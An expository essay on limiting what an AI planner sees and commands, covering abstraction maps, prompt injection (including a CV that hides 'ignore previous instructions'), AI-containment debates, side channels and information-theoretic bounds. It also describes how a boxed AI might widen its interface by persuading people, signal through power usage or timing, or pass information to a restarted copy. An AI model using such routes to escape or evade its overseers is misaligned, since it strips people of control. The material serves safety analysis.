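# Restricting what an AI planner can see and do: limits, guarantees and leaks

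## The parts of a restricted planner

A restricted planner is an AI component that decides what a system should do next but does not act on the world directly. Other software gives it a simplified description of the current situation, and it replies with a command from a short list. Another program works out the details and carries out the command. The planner may be a large language model (a program trained on large amounts of text to predict what comes next), a classical search program, or a kind of program that doesn't exist yet. Its interface is everything through which it receives information or issues commands, including accidental connections such as a network cable that someone forgot to unplug.

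Designers restrict planners for three reasons, which they often fail to distinguish. Some distrust the planner itself. The engineer K. Eric Drexler, for example, proposed using narrow interfaces to get useful work out of highly capable AI. Others mostly trust the planner but not the web pages and emails it has to read. Still others rent the planner from an outside company and don't want that company to see their files. A design that serves one of these purposes can be useless for another, even though the designs look similar.

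### Once around the loop

For example, in a warehouse with 16 zones and one automated forklift, the loop starts with the full state of the world: where every pallet is, what it contains and who ordered it, how much charge the forklift has left, the puddle in zone 4, and the man who has just walked in. An abstraction map is a rule that reduces this state to one percept, the single item of information that the planner sees each minute. Here the percept is the forklift's zone and one of three flags (idle, busy or failed), such as "zone 7, idle".

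The planner then issues a coarse command, which names a result or a routine and leaves the details to other software. It has only two kinds of command, "move a pallet from zone i to zone j" and "wait". The execution layer picks the pallet and the route, sets the speed, and brakes for the man with no phone. The abstraction map then produces a new percept from the changed world, and the loop starts again.

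The execution layer has to know far more than the planner does, and it also sends results back to the planner. *PLANTWIN* (Yu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes this loop for a language model on a remote server that plans work on somebody's private files. Local software reduces the real environment X to a cut-down view Z, and the remote planner turns Z into a plan P. Local software then checks the plan, runs it on the real files and returns a result Y. It cleans Y in much the same way as Z, because returning raw results would undo the filtering of the view.

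On the command side, *Secure-CUA* (Choudhary, Christodorescu and colleagues, 2026) splits a computer-use agent, a program that operates ordinary software through its screen, into two stages. The first chooses an action, such as "type this text into the Description field". The second finds that field on the screen and produces the click and keystrokes. The paper notes that a single model may do both in one call, which leaves no interface between the stages to restrict.

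### Whom the operator has to trust

Each step relies on the previous one without checking it. *Position* (2026), a paper on layered safeguards for language-model agents, illustrates this with a delivery robot that takes requests from a caregiver. The top layer assumes that the request comes from an authorised user and, on that assumption, guarantees that the plan visits only rooms to which this user may send the robot. The layer below takes that guarantee as its own assumption. An unauthorised person who has the caregiver's login can therefore send the robot to the wrong room even if every layer works correctly.

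*Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026) argues that people write rules for agents at one level of description and have to enforce them at another. For example, "Never block a fire exit" is a rule about a building, but the warehouse interface has only zone numbers, so somebody has to work out which zones contain fire exits and keep that list current. The paper also stresses complete mediation, the requirement that every way of performing an operation passes a security check. If the planner's server can also reach the loading-dock doors over the office network, the planner can do more than its command list shows.

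Who has to get what right depends on who the adversary is:

| | Limiting a planner that may be unsafe | Shielding a trusted planner from hostile data | Hiding secrets from an outside planner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adversary | The planner | Whoever can plant text or images in its input | Whoever runs the planner and reads its input |
| Abstraction map | Must be truthful about anything the safety rules depend on | Must keep hostile content out, or cut it down to harmless values | Must drop the secrets |
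| Planner | Nobody relies on it | Must be sound when its input is clean | May be curious, but should plan in good faith |
| Execution layer | Must refuse forbidden commands | Must act on the target the planner meant | Must keep secrets out of the results it returns |
| Guarantee | No permitted commands lead to a forbidden state | Hostile data affects commands only in ways fixed beforehand | The planner's view gives away nothing, or no more than a set amount |

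### When the planner is the problem

If the planner might be badly trained, make things up or pursue goals nobody gave it, no guarantee can depend on its behaviour. *Trustworthy agentic lunar robotics* (Huang, Wei and colleagues, 2026) therefore treats the planner in its safety proofs as an arbitrary function, possibly a random one.

One proposed scheme controls a rover that repairs equipment at an uncrewed lunar base. A power unit has failed, the stored spare part doesn't work, and the only working ones are in a neighbouring unit that is still live. Pulling one out permanently ruins the connector, so flight rules require approval from Earth, which takes about five minutes. A language model might well propose pulling it out at once. Under the scheme, the rover acts on the planner's assumptions whenever it can undo the result, since a wrong guess then only wastes time. Before an irreversible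 step, the executor must have verified every precondition by measurement, and it never adds the planner's claims to its record of established facts. No planner, however bad, can therefore trigger an irreversible action on a false precondition. In 21,000 simulated trials with accurate sensors, the scheme produced no hazardous actions, while a rule that acts on unverified assumptions produced one in 7% of them.

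The proof requires that conclusive sensor readings are correct and that each action changes only what its description lists. Engineers therefore have to trust the sensors and action descriptions, which they can test before launch, instead of a neural network. That seems like a good exchange, but the proof covers only safety. Whether the repair gets finished still depends on the planner.

### When the data is the problem

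Shielding a trusted planner matters mostly because of prompt injection, which is text planted in data that a language model reads so that the model treats the text as an instruction. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a December 2025 post from the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, David C gives the example of a recruiter who asks a model to score a CV. The candidate has hidden an instruction in the CV to ignore previous instructions and approve it for interview.

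The name comes from SQL injection, an attack in which text typed into a web form runs as a database command. Programmers can fully prevent SQL injection because a database engine can handle commands and data separately. A language model receives both as a single sequence of tokens (words and pieces of words) and predicts the next token, with no such separation. David C therefore calls the model an "inherently confusable deputy", a privileged system that an outsider can manipulate into misusing its privileges, and thinks there is a good chance that no complete fix will ever be found.

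*SoK* (2026), a survey of attack methods, reports a broad consensus that defenders can contain prompt injection but not solve it. Models differ enormously in how vulnerable they are. iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models* gives figures from the security company Gray Swan, which show that attacks succeeded within 15 attempts 2.3% of the time against Google's Gemini 4 Argon and 94.3% of the time against Nvidia's Nemotron 3.5 Super VL. Even 2.3%, though impressively low, leaves a risk, because an attacker on the open internet can try more than 15 times. A successful attack can also do more harm when the model can act. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (2026) notes that a model with credentials can be the route to leaked data or unauthorised changes, where a plain chatbot would only have given a bad answer.

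An interface can keep hostile text away from the planner altogether. In Choudhary and colleagues' running example, a shopkeeper named Bob asks his agent to copy a customer's review into a product's Description field, and the review contains an instruction to paste it into the Title field. The agent may obey the review and choose Title. Even if it correctly chooses Description, a misleading advertisement on the same page may trick the stage that locates the field, so that the click lands in Title.

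Their remedy is to fix the form of the action before the agent handles anything untrusted. Write T for the trusted part of the screen and U for the untrusted part. The action must equal f(T, g(U)) for every possible U, where g picks out the values that U may contribute and f determines how the agent may use them. For Bob, g returns the review as a plain string, and f allows that string only as the text to type. They trust the user's instruction, the application's own labels and buttons, the model and its parameters, the software that runs it all, and the sorting of the screen into T and U. Someone who distrusts the planner could not reasonably include the model in that list.

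*On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection* (2026) instead calls an agent secure if it leaks nothing that a hypothetical version of it would not also leak. That version carries out the same plan, but its model never follows instructions in untrusted content. An agent that meets this definition can still leak whatever the task itself reveals.

Cruder filters also work. *Kaer* (2026), a paper on repairing plans halfway through a job, cites earlier defences that pass privileged components only true-or-false values, numbers, or choices from a fixed list. The warehouse percept is of this kind. A pallet label that reads "send everything to zone 16" has no effect, because no percept can express that instruction. But a narrow percept can still carry false information. Somebody who throws a tarpaulin over a sensor, so that the forklift shows up as failed all day, will still steer the planner.

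Some designers restrict what the planner can do instead of what it can see. *Trustworthy Agentic AI Requires Deterministic Architectural Boundaries* (2026) describes a planner that reads unfiltered hostile documents but can only propose actions, and a separate worker that carries out those that pass a gate. The design accounts for the possibility that someone may already have fooled the planner. David C similarly prioritizes safeguards on what the system can do over attempts to stop bad content from reaching the model.

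### When the planner belongs to someone else

Yu and colleagues treat the remote planner as honest but curious, meaning that it produces plans as asked but may try to infer whatever it can from everything it sees. They trust only the local side. The planner receives a description of each file, such as "document, restricted, recent, medium size", without its name, path or text.

The planner can remember every view it has received, every operation it requested, and the timing. From these it might work out which real file an entry stands for, that the same file appeared in two sessions, or what kind of project it is working on. Yu and colleagues want the chance of a correct identification to stay at or below 1/k + δ, where k is the number of objects the target could be and δ is a small allowance. They offer only mitigation for the nature of the project, since a planner needs some structure to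 plan at all. The strict ideal is noninterference, which means that changing the hidden information changes nothing the planner can see.

Control over actions is also separate from control over observations, and confusing limits with secrecy causes real problems here. A sandbox (a sealed-off area in which a program runs) can stop a planner from deleting anything outside one folder while still letting it read every file inside. This limits what the planner can do but doesn't keep those files secret. The warehouse instead restricts what the planner sees. Customers' names never reach it, but whoever rents out the planner still learns how busy the warehouse is at every hour of the day.

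### Training data, monitoring and the off switch

An interface limit applies while the planner runs, whereas a limit on training data applies earlier, when developers leave material out so that a model never learns it. If the warehouse planner is a language model, narrowing its percept doesn't remove what it learned in training. That includes how forklifts work and what solvents do near heaters, and perhaps the floor plan too, if somebody once put it online.

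Yu and colleagues observe that differential privacy, which adds measured noise to hide each record's contribution, suits training and aggregate statistics better than the text a planner needs right now. *SecPO* (2026) describes defences that train a model on simulated injections until it follows only the part of its input marked as the prompt. The model is then less likely to obey planted text, but it still receives that text, and someone must label the trusted parts beforehand.

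Monitoring means recording what the planner does and looking for trouble. It detects a command only after it has run, whereas leaving the command out of the interface prevents it from running at all. Help Net Security's *Your AI agent's system prompt is not a security control* (2026) covers guidance from the SANS Institute, a security training body, and from Amazon's cloud division, which sells security tools. The guidance proposes measuring exposure in minutes, although agents act in milliseconds. It also recommends interface limits of the kind described here: filtering records by the user's permissions before they reach the model, and refusing any tool call that no rule allows.

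A list of permitted commands can also fail, even if it is short, when it includes the commands an attacker needs. *Prompt Injection Remains Unsolved, OWASP Researcher Warns* (Infosecurity Magazine, 2026) reports that Ariel Fogel, a contributor to the security project OWASP, told a conference about attacks in which such lists made the attacker's work easier because they already approved every command he needed.

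Shutting the system off ends the loop but doesn't change what the system did in the minutes before. Someone also has to decide to shut it off in time, and in the warehouse doing so may leave a pallet hanging in the air. A sensible operator would want an off switch and a monitor as well as a narrow interface.

### How much gets through

A bit is the information in the answer to one yes-or-no question whose answers are equally likely. Picking one of n equally likely possibilities takes log₂ n bits, so picking one of 8 takes 3 bits. Channel capacity is the most information, in bits, that a channel can carry per use or per unit of time. A noiseless channel with n possible messages has a capacity of log₂ n bits per message.

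The warehouse planner's percept is one of 16 zones with one of 3 flags. That makes 48 possible percepts, or at most 5.58 bits a minute. A move command names a starting zone and a different destination, which gives 16 × 15 = 240 possible commands. Adding "wait" makes 241, or at most 7.91 bits a minute. Over a 480-minute shift, the planner can receive at most about 2,680 bits and send at most about 3,800. At 8 bits a character, that is about 335 characters of text in and 475 out.

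These are upper limits, and the actual flow is usually lower because a percept the planner could have predicted carries little information. If the planner predicts the next percept correctly nine times in ten, and the other 47 percepts are equally likely when it is wrong, it receives about 1.02 bits per minute, or about 490 bits over the day.

The ceilings also cover only the declared channels. If the planner may answer at any second within the minute, and something records which second it chose, the timing could carry up to 5.91 more bits that the ceilings don't include.

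The figures so far also don't show which command sequences would cause harm. A planner with 241 choices a minute has 241⁴⁸⁰ possible sequences in a shift, a number with more than 1,100 digits. A single command can cause harm if it sets a pallet of solvent down beside a heater and the execution layer has no rule against it. *Faramesh* (2026) describes a checkpoint for agents' actions and states that the checkpoint does not guarantee, among other things, that the policy is correct or that the recorded action matches what the action will do in the world.

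## Arguments over whether a narrow interface can contain a capable planner

The warehouse planner receives at most about 2,680 bits a shift. Whether that is a little or a lot depends on how clever the planner is. Most of the writing on this question concerns planners far cleverer than any that existed at the time, so the writers relied on arguments and stories because they couldn't run the experiment.

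A valid argument shows what follows from its premises, so anyone who rejects the conclusion has to say which premise is false. A thought experiment can describe a coherent case in which something happens, which would refute the claim that it is impossible. Neither can show how likely that case is, because the author picked the details.

### Learning ability without knowledge

In *MDL Intelligence Distillation*, a report for Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, Drexler (2015) supposes that AI systems can improve themselves rapidly, nobody understands how they work inside, commercial pressure guarantees that people will use them, and nobody knows how to make powerful AI agents safe. He wants a way to get useful answers from such systems in the meantime.

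His first step separates the ability to learn from what a system knows. Developers set an AI system the task of producing the smallest system that can still pass a set of learning tests. MDL stands for minimum description length, a measure of how compactly one can write the system down. In his notation:

Improve(initial-AI, initial-AI, metric(tasks, min-MDL)) → MDL-distilled-AI

The first item in the brackets is the system that does the rewriting, the second is the system it rewrites (here a copy of itself), and the third scores the result on size, provided it passes the tests. Facts take up room and a teacher can put them back later, so a system optimised for size should drop them. Drexler's main example is vocabulary. Infants learn to speak without knowing any words at first, so a general learner doesn't need to start with them. It also couldn't work them out by logic alone, which can't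 determine what language the people outside speak. He thinks the same is true of most of biology, and of the parts of chemistry that depend on quantities such as the mass of the electron. This leaves roughly mathematics, logic and statistics. Detailed plans for acting in the world should disappear too, because they are full of facts that the learning tests don't require.

The rest of the scheme keeps unwanted facts from coming back. Under what Drexler calls knowledge metering, developers control and audit everything the small learner is taught. Each copy gets a curriculum in one speciality, such as theorem proving or aircraft design, with nothing about politics. Tasks can also reveal facts about the outside world, so developers can restart the system from a saved checkpoint before each one, erasing what it learned from earlier tasks. The system receives tasks and returns results only in the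 notation of its field, such as mathematical expressions or engineering specifications. Drexler compares these fixed interfaces to service APIs, the set formats in which one program requests work from another.

He sketches an engineering office built this way. The customer chats and draws with one program, and a second program turns the conversation into a formal physical description. Only that description reaches the design programs, so the second program serves as their abstraction map. Other programs simulate and score the designs, and the good ones go into a catalogue. The office gets better at engineering even though the design programs keep no information about customers.

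In the warehouse, a planner that keeps its memory could receive up to about 978,000 bits in a year of daily shifts, while one that restarts each morning never holds more than 2,680. But a restart clears only the planner's memory and leaves the warehouse as it was, so the planner may still be able to pass information to the next day's copy. If a move from an empty zone returns "failed", the planner can empty zone 3 at night, and the next day's copy can detect this by trying a move from that zone. This works only if that copy would think to check.

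Drexler acknowledges that it "may be extraordinarily hard to judge" how much a system could infer from samples of everyday knowledge. He also says that the techniques can't ensure safety by themselves, because someone could assemble safe specialists into a dangerous whole. There is no sharp line between designing a circuit and planning a strategy, since both consist of finding means to an end.

He considers whether a hostile system might hide its plans inside structures that the learning tests need. He replies that distillation would replace those structures with fresh, simpler ones, and that nobody needs to understand a convoluted structure to discard it. This works only if the system doing the rewriting is honest, but in his formula that is the same system that might be hostile. He therefore has to assume that developers can return to an early checkpoint from before the AI had anything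 to hide.

*Inference Speed is Not Unbounded*, a post by a pseudonymous computer scientist who has done AI research at Amazon and Google Brain, gives a reason to doubt the first step. It argues that intelligence consists mostly of reusable patterns stored from earlier data, so a superintelligence that knows nothing is a contradiction. As evidence, it cites GPT-2, an early language model that could identify images reasonably well with little modification. Patterns learned from text apparently helped with pictures, which suggests that knowledge isn't separated by subject as cleanly as a metered curriculum requires. Drexler could answer that his learner has to lack particular facts, not general patterns, and that he explicitly allows it generic lessons in how to learn.

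Nobody measured what today's language models learned. In *Safety Cases*, Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues (2024) consider removing dangerous facts afterwards and continually testing whether the model has relearned them. They expect this to block some plans completely, since certain cyberattacks may be impossible without facts about the server's operating system. But they rate the argument as only weak to moderate in strength, because a model can persuade someone to help it without knowing any particular fact.

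### How much to withhold

Babcock, Kramar and Yampolskiy (2017), in *Guidelines for Artificial Intelligence Containment*, sort restrictions into light, medium and heavy, partly by how much inconvenience researchers would tolerate. Light restrictions on information withhold whatever would obviously help an AI escape: personal details of the researchers, books on psychology and negotiation, and manuals for the machines it runs on. A filter may help, but a large dataset can easily contain something the researchers meant to leave out.

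In the medium version, the AI deals only with a virtual world or some other well-defined domain that holds few clues about anything outside, to keep it from working out that it is software running in the real world. They suggest that DeepMind's program for playing Atari games arguably already worked under this limit. The heavy version also puts the AI's own computations inside the virtual world and requires a proof that even a full description of that world isn't enough to deduce anything significant about ours, though they doubt that anyone can supply one.

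Security engineers usually reject designs that depend on the attacker's ignorance. Babcock and colleagues think ignorance is worth more when containing an AI, because the researchers control everything it learns from. However, keeping an AI ignorant of what people want hinders value learning, a popular hope for making AI safe in which a system learns what people want and then helps them get it. An AI would need the same information to manipulate people. Babcock and colleagues regard containment as a way to test AI systems while developers fix them, and don't expect it to hold forever.

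The conflict with value learning is one case of a dilemma associated with the philosopher David Chalmers, whose 2010 work Clymer and colleagues cite among the early writing on control. A system told nothing about the world can't help with it, but anything the system learns in order to help also gives it more to reason from. How serious this is depends on the task. Withholding facts about people doesn't hinder a theorem prover, but a planner that draws up hospital rotas has to know who works nights, who is off sick and perhaps who dislikes whom.

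To choose a sensible limit, designers would have to know how much a capable system can infer from a given amount of data. Babcock and colleagues found no agreement on this. They contrast the AI-risk writer Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has speculated that a very small amount of data would reveal much of how the world works, with Dileep George, a co-founder of the AI company Vicarious, who has argued that acquiring knowledge requires a lot of gradual observation.

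### The falling apple

Yudkowsky's *That Alien Message* (2008) is a parable in which humans stand for an AI in a box and slow-witted aliens stand for its developers. On an Earth where the average IQ is 140, stars begin to change brightness, one each second, and each change delivers one bit. They stop after 4,194,304 bits, or about seven weeks. Scientists spend ten years studying the pattern. Some conclude that it is a picture of objects in a five-dimensional space, and others that it encodes a cellular automaton, a grid of cells that change by simple rules. Then a second picture starts, and its first 128 bits rule out the automaton theories. By the fifth picture, the scientists can predict almost exactly what they will see.

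Yudkowsky then claims that a superintelligence watching a webcam would have thought of general relativity, Einstein's theory of gravity, "as a hypothesis" by the third frame of a falling apple, though he allows that Newton's theory might rank above it. *[SEQ RERUN] That Alien Message*, which reintroduced the story to readers, gives a more modest summary, in which a huge team of cryptographers and physicists could deduce from a frame or two something on the order of Galileo's account of falling bodies.

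He accepts that data limit what can be inferred. One bit can be expected to eliminate at most half of the remaining probability, a repeated message adds nothing, and a bit uncorrelated with a quantity carries no information about it. But he objects that people who hear "there is a limit" assume it is low. A shift's 2,680 bits could in principle single out one possibility among 2²⁶⁸⁰, a number with 807 digits. However, the warehouse planner would need over four years of daily shifts to receive as many bits as one alien picture contains, and those bits would be about a forklift's location.

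titotal (2023), in *Could a superintelligence deduce general relativity from a falling apple?*, replies as a computational physicist. titotal reads the claim as being about deduction, so that the superintelligence would give Newton's law a high probability after three frames and relativity a decent one after a frame each of the apple and some grass. A webcam can't support that. Newton's law says that masses attract each other, but two apples falling side by side show no sign of it. At half a metre apart they pull on each other with a few trillionths of a newton, while a gentle breeze pushes on each with about 0.02 newtons, billions of times as much. Henry Cavendish did measure the attraction between two balls, but he needed a 160 kg ball, a specially built balance and a cage to keep out the draughts.

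The frames also fit many other theories. The ground might pull on everything with a constant force, or apples might have some property like electric charge. To get Newton's explanation, the superintelligence has to suppose that an object some 25 orders of magnitude heavier than anything in view lies out of shot, and a preference for simple theories counts against that. More footage hardly helps, since frame 2,001 adds little to the first 2,000. At the end, titotal reveals that the essay's pictures of an apple and of grass were computer graphics, whose code included no relativity.

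Another of titotal's rival theories is that the camera is on a steadily accelerating spaceship. Einstein began working toward general relativity from much the same thought, that a person in a closed room can't tell steady acceleration from gravity. A reasoner who wrote out titotal's list would therefore be quite close to having relativity as a hypothesis, but would have no good reason to believe it.

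That resolves much of the disagreement. Yudkowsky claims that the right theory would be on the list, and titotal denies that it would be near the top, so both can be right. They still disagree about how far reasoning can replace observation. Yudkowsky expects a powerful enough reasoner to need very little data, because the laws of physics are simple and it can search through simple theories in order. titotal thinks that simplicity often favours the wrong theory until somebody builds the equipment to isolate one variable. I think titotal has the stronger case about the webcam. It is less reassuring about planners, as titotal acknowledges by granting that no real system would have so little data.

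Unlike a webcam, a restricted planner can also act and see what happens, so it can run experiments, although only those its commands allow. What it can infer also depends on the kind of fact. The laws of physics are short and hold everywhere, which makes them among the easiest facts to work out by reasoning. A password or the name of the night guard is arbitrary, so preferring simple theories doesn't help the planner guess it, just as it wouldn't help the planner choose English over Klingon. Even the humans in Yudkowsky's story learn most of what they know about the aliens' minds after the aliens start talking to them.

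*Inference Speed is Not Unbounded* adds that data can settle a question without anyone being able to work out the answer. A map of a few hundred cities determines the shortest route through all of them, but trying every route would outlast the universe. Encryption depends on the same gap. (Cleverer methods do find the exact shortest route on many maps of that size, so the gap is sometimes smaller than it looks.)

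A language model trained on physics textbooks has already learned relativity and doesn't need to derive it from watching an apple fall. The important factor is how much such a planner can infer about its own situation from a few slight cues, which researchers can measure.

### Getting a wider interface

The humans in the story escape the limits of their one-bit-a-second channel. Once the aliens show them how to reply, they spend about half an hour of alien time learning alien psychology and talking their way into internet access. Five minutes later they understand the network. Within three alien days, or half a billion years for the humans, they have tricked somebody into mixing vials whose contents build tiny machines that the humans control.

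billjackson7, in *Interface-bound agents #2*, turns this pattern into a hypothesis: a sufficiently intelligent agent with a narrow interface will generally be able to widen it, use the wider interface to widen it again, and so on. The author labels the post as exploratory, admits to being new to control theory, and expects to have some of the mathematics wrong. It is still useful, because it separates what an agent can improve by thinking from what it can improve only by changing hardware.

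The post borrows a standard model from control theory. Let x(t) be the true state of the world at time t, y(t) the sensor readings, u(t) the commands, and x̂(t) the agent's estimate of the state. Then:

y(t) = Cx(t)

x̂(t+1) = Ax̂(t) + Bu(t) + L[y(t) − Cx̂(t)]

u(t) = −Kx̂(t)

A describes how the world changes by itself, B describes how commands change it, and C describes what the sensors pick up. The term in square brackets is the difference between what the sensors show and what the agent's estimate predicted. L determines how the agent uses this difference to correct its estimate, and K turns the estimate into the next command.

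A cleverer agent can find a better L or K without physically changing anything. For example, it might recover speech from a silent video by noticing how objects vibrate, though it can never extract more information than the channel's capacity allows. To change B or C, it needs new motors or cameras, so it must build them, buy them or persuade somebody to install them. billjackson7 also counts hacking existing sensors as this kind of change, with some hesitation.

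The reachable set is the set of all states that some sequence of permitted commands can bring about, so a better K cannot enlarge it, although the post suggests that in some systems it does. A cleverer agent only chooses better among sequences that the set already covers. The same reasoning applies to widening the interface. If some sequence of permitted commands would lead a technician to install a camera, then "camera installed" was in the reachable set from the start. A designer who leaves people out of the calculation will underestimate the set.

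A planner can widen its channel through a person only if its message reaches someone who has the power to grant access and agrees to do so. The new access must then offer a way to gain more, and nobody must notice in time to stop it. In Yudkowsky's story, the humans have all of these conditions in their favor, along with aeons to think between replies. The story is good evidence that a narrow channel doesn't guarantee containment, but it gives almost no support to the word "generally" in the hypothesis.

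Babcock and colleagues looked up major virtualisation and sandboxing products and found that every one had critical vulnerabilities discovered within the previous two years. They also list routes that don't look like part of the interface, such as a computation that shapes the computer's power-usage graph into a message. For the heaviest containment, they suggest allowing only a few yes-or-no answers, securely shuffled before anyone reads them, so that the AI can't spell out an argument. Their only evidence on persuasion came from informal role-playing experiments, in which one person plays an AI trying to talk another into releasing it. These experiments show which arguments people try, but not how well a trained team with good procedures would resist.

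### Harm through the interface as it stands

An agent may be able to cause harm without a wider interface. billjackson7 treats this as a separate case and gives the example of an AI that designs a dangerous virus and emails the design to a laboratory, which makes the virus. If the agent was allowed to send email, nothing has escaped and no alarm for unauthorised access goes off.

The two cases call for different defences. Widening the interface takes extra steps, and each is a chance to detect or block the agent. Direct harm may take only one permitted command, like the one that puts solvent beside a heater, so the execution layer has to check whether commands are harmful. Limiting how many bits the planner can send doesn't help much, because that command carries no more information than a safe one.

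Domain-specific notation has the same weakness. It stops Drexler's design programs from flattering the customer, but a dangerous design can still be written in valid notation, and the office exists to produce designs that people will build. His simulators catch only the faults they model. Clymer and colleagues describe a harder version of the problem, in which AI systems working on biotechnology suggest long amino-acid sequences for people to feed into protein-making machines. The interface is extremely narrow, but the people using it cannot tell what the sequences do.

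Clymer and colleagues combine both cases in one safety case, a structured argument that a system is unlikely to cause a catastrophe in a particular setting. Their argument for isolation has to rule out widening by establishing that the AI can influence the world only through a small number of intended channels. It also has to rule out direct harm by establishing that the AI can't cause an unacceptable outcome through those channels. A developer who shows that the sandbox is sound still has to establish the second claim.

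"Safety Cases: How to Justify the Safety of Advanced AI Systems" (March 2024) rates the argument from isolation as strong on practicality, meaning that a leading AI company could put it together within about a year without fundamental research. It also rates the argument's maximum strength as strong, meaning that it could bring catastrophic risk down to an acceptable level without help from other arguments. These ratings are the judgements of four people, not measurements. In support, the paper notes that GPT-4 seemed far from able to copy itself out of its developer's servers. Developers would have to show such a margin again for every later model.

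Scalability is how useful a system can become before the argument stops applying. They rate isolation weak on this measure in their summary box, but "moderate" in the heading over their explanation. Weak fits their definitions better. A "moderate" argument must cover systems that automate at least half of all cognitive work, by economic value, in a large economy, and they say that isolated systems can't do this because most such work involves interacting with the world. So the low rating comes from lost usefulness, which is Chalmers's dilemma again, and not from a finding that clever systems escape.

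They do worry about escape when they discuss control measures in general. Developers test such measures with a red team, a group that looks for ways around them. The team has advantages, since it knows the defences and can try again after each failure, but it may not think of the plan that a system producing superhuman work would use.

*Bounded AI might be viable* proposes handling that uncertainty by limiting a system's capabilities along several dimensions, so that its impact stays bounded and people can interrupt it even if it is scheming against them. Like Drexler's distillation, this works only if developers can remove the dangerous abilities and keep the useful ones.

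## What can be proved about limits on information and commands

Drexler, Yudkowsky and titotal were arguing about what a very clever planner could do with very little. Some limits hold for every possible planner, however clever, because they follow from what the interface lets through and how the world responds to each command. Most of the proofs come from control theory and robotics, where engineers want to know how little a machine can sense or do and still finish its job. A safety engineer can use the same results to find out how much sensing or control to remove to make a harmful job impossible.

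### Entropy and mutual information

Entropy measures uncertainty in bits. It is roughly the average number of yes-or-no questions somebody would have to ask to find out the answer, if they chose the questions well. Let X be the forklift's zone and p(x) the probability that it is in zone x. Then:

H(X) = −Σ p(x) log₂ p(x)

If a forklift is equally likely to be in any of 16 zones, its location has an entropy of 4 bits. If it spends half its time in zone 1 and is otherwise equally likely to be in any of the other 15, the entropy falls to about 2.95 bits, because asking "is it in zone 1?" is enough to locate it half the time. If it never leaves zone 1, the entropy is zero.

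Mutual information is the amount by which learning one thing reduces uncertainty about another, on average. Cao and Feito (2012), in *Open Problems on Information and Feedback Controlled Systems*, write it as:

I(X;C) = H(X) − H(X|C)

H(X|C) is the average entropy left in X once C is known. If a planner learns which block of four zones the forklift is in, four zones remain possible, so 2 bits of entropy are left. The entropy was 4 bits before, so the percept carried 4 − 2 = 2 bits about the zone. A percept about the weather in another city would carry no information about the zone.

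### What a percept is worth in one step

Engineers distinguish open-loop control, which acts without looking, from closed-loop control, which looks first. Touchette and Lloyd (2000), in *Information-Theoretic Limits of Control*, proved a limit on how much looking can help. Write X for the state before the command, X′ for the state afterwards, and C for the command the planner chose. The entropy removed is ΔH = H(X) − H(X′), and:

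ΔH(closed) ≤ ΔH(open) + I(X;C)

The first term on the right is the most entropy that the planner could remove with a single command chosen without observing the state. The second is the information that the planner's choice carries about the state. Each bit the planner sees can therefore reduce entropy by at most one extra bit. Entropy matters because steering a system to a chosen state means reducing many possible states to few. Touchette and Lloyd call this reduction a prerequisite for control, though control takes more than that.

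For example, suppose the 16 zones form a ring, with zone 16 next to zone 1, and the planner can only shift the forklift some number of zones around it. The forklift is equally likely to be in any zone, so its position has 4 bits of entropy. The planner sees only which block the forklift is in (zones 1–4, 5–8, 9–12 or 13–16), which gives it 2 bits of information. A shift by itself removes no entropy, because all 16 positions remain equally likely. The planner can therefore remove at most 0 + 2 = 2 bits.

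The planner can remove exactly that many bits, and no planner could remove more in a single step. If the forklift is in the first block, the planner waits. Otherwise, it moves the forklift back by four, eight or twelve zones. The forklift is then in the first block but could be in any of its four zones, so 2 bits of uncertainty remain.

Touchette and Lloyd's longer treatment, *Information-theoretic approach to the study of control systems* (2004), contains a continuous version of this case. A quantity is equally likely to lie anywhere in an interval of width ε, and a sensor shows only which cell of width Δ it is in. If ε is a whole multiple of Δ, the controller can remove log₂(ε/Δ) bits of uncertainty, which is exactly the amount of information the sensor supplies. For the ring, ε = 16 and Δ = 4.

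The proof uses two inequalities. Once the planner has chosen its command, the remaining uncertainty about the state averages H(X|C), and the command can reduce that by at most ΔH(open), so H(X′|C) ≥ H(X|C) − ΔH(open). Someone who doesn't know which command the planner chose is at least as uncertain about the result as someone who does, so H(X′) ≥ H(X′|C). Combining the inequalities and subtracting from H(X) gives the bound.

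The first term is the most uncertainty that a command could remove without looking, from any starting distribution, not just the one the system actually starts from. Suppose the planner has four commands, "clear block 1" to "clear block 4", each of which sends the forklift to zone 1 if it is in the named block and otherwise does nothing. The first term is then 2.32 bits, which is what "clear block 2" removes when the forklift is equally likely to be in zone 1 or in any of the four zones of block 2. Adding the 2 bits of percept gives a ceiling of 4.32 bits. A designer who used the actual starting distribution, an even spread over 16 zones, would get a first term of only 0.73 bits and a ceiling of 2.73. That ceiling is wrong, because a planner that sees which block the forklift is in can name that block and always send the forklift to zone 1, which removes all 4 bits.

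A planner may also get less than the ceiling. Touchette and Lloyd's standard example is a system with two states and a controller that can only flip it or leave it alone, like a warehouse door with a single toggle button. Suppose the sensor on the door is wrong one time in ten. If the door is open half the time, the sensor supplies 0.53 bits, and a planner that acts on it removes all 0.53. If the door is open only a tenth of the time, the sensor supplies 0.21 bits, but a planner that obeys it leaves the door open a tenth of the time, exactly as before. (A sensor that is always wrong, on the other hand, is as good as one that is always right.)

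### A command that needs no percept

If we add a "go to the dock" command to the ring, where the dock is zone 1, the planner can send the forklift to zone 1 from any zone. This removes all 4 bits of uncertainty about the forklift's location without the planner needing a percept.

This doesn't break the bound, because the first term has risen from 0 to 4. Touchette and Lloyd call such commands many-to-one because they bring several starting states to the same result. They observe that a controller needs information only because its actions rearrange the states, and that it could do without information if its actions were many-to-one. One powerful command of this kind can therefore make a limit on perception useless.

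The execution layer must still locate the forklift before driving it to the dock, but the location never passes through the planner, so limiting the planner's percept doesn't restrict it. This is a serious problem for restricted planners because coarse commands name results, and such commands are usually many-to-one. "Cancel every open order" and "delete all files older than a month" work just as well for a planner that has seen neither the orders nor the files. A designer who narrows an untrusted planner's percept should therefore review the command list first.

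### How few commands can limit a planner

W. Ross Ashby, an English psychiatrist and a pioneer of cybernetics (the study of control and communication in machines and living things), published a forerunner of this result in 1956. Suppose a disturbance takes one of d forms, and a regulator sees it and picks one of r responses. Suppose also that under any one response, different disturbances always lead to different outcomes. Each response then produces a given outcome for at most one disturbance, so at most r disturbances can end in the same outcome, and the d disturbances must produce at least d/r different outcomes. In bits, the regulator can reduce the variety of outcomes from log₂ d by at most log₂ r. Ashby called this the law of requisite variety, using "variety" for the number of possibilities that somebody can tell apart.

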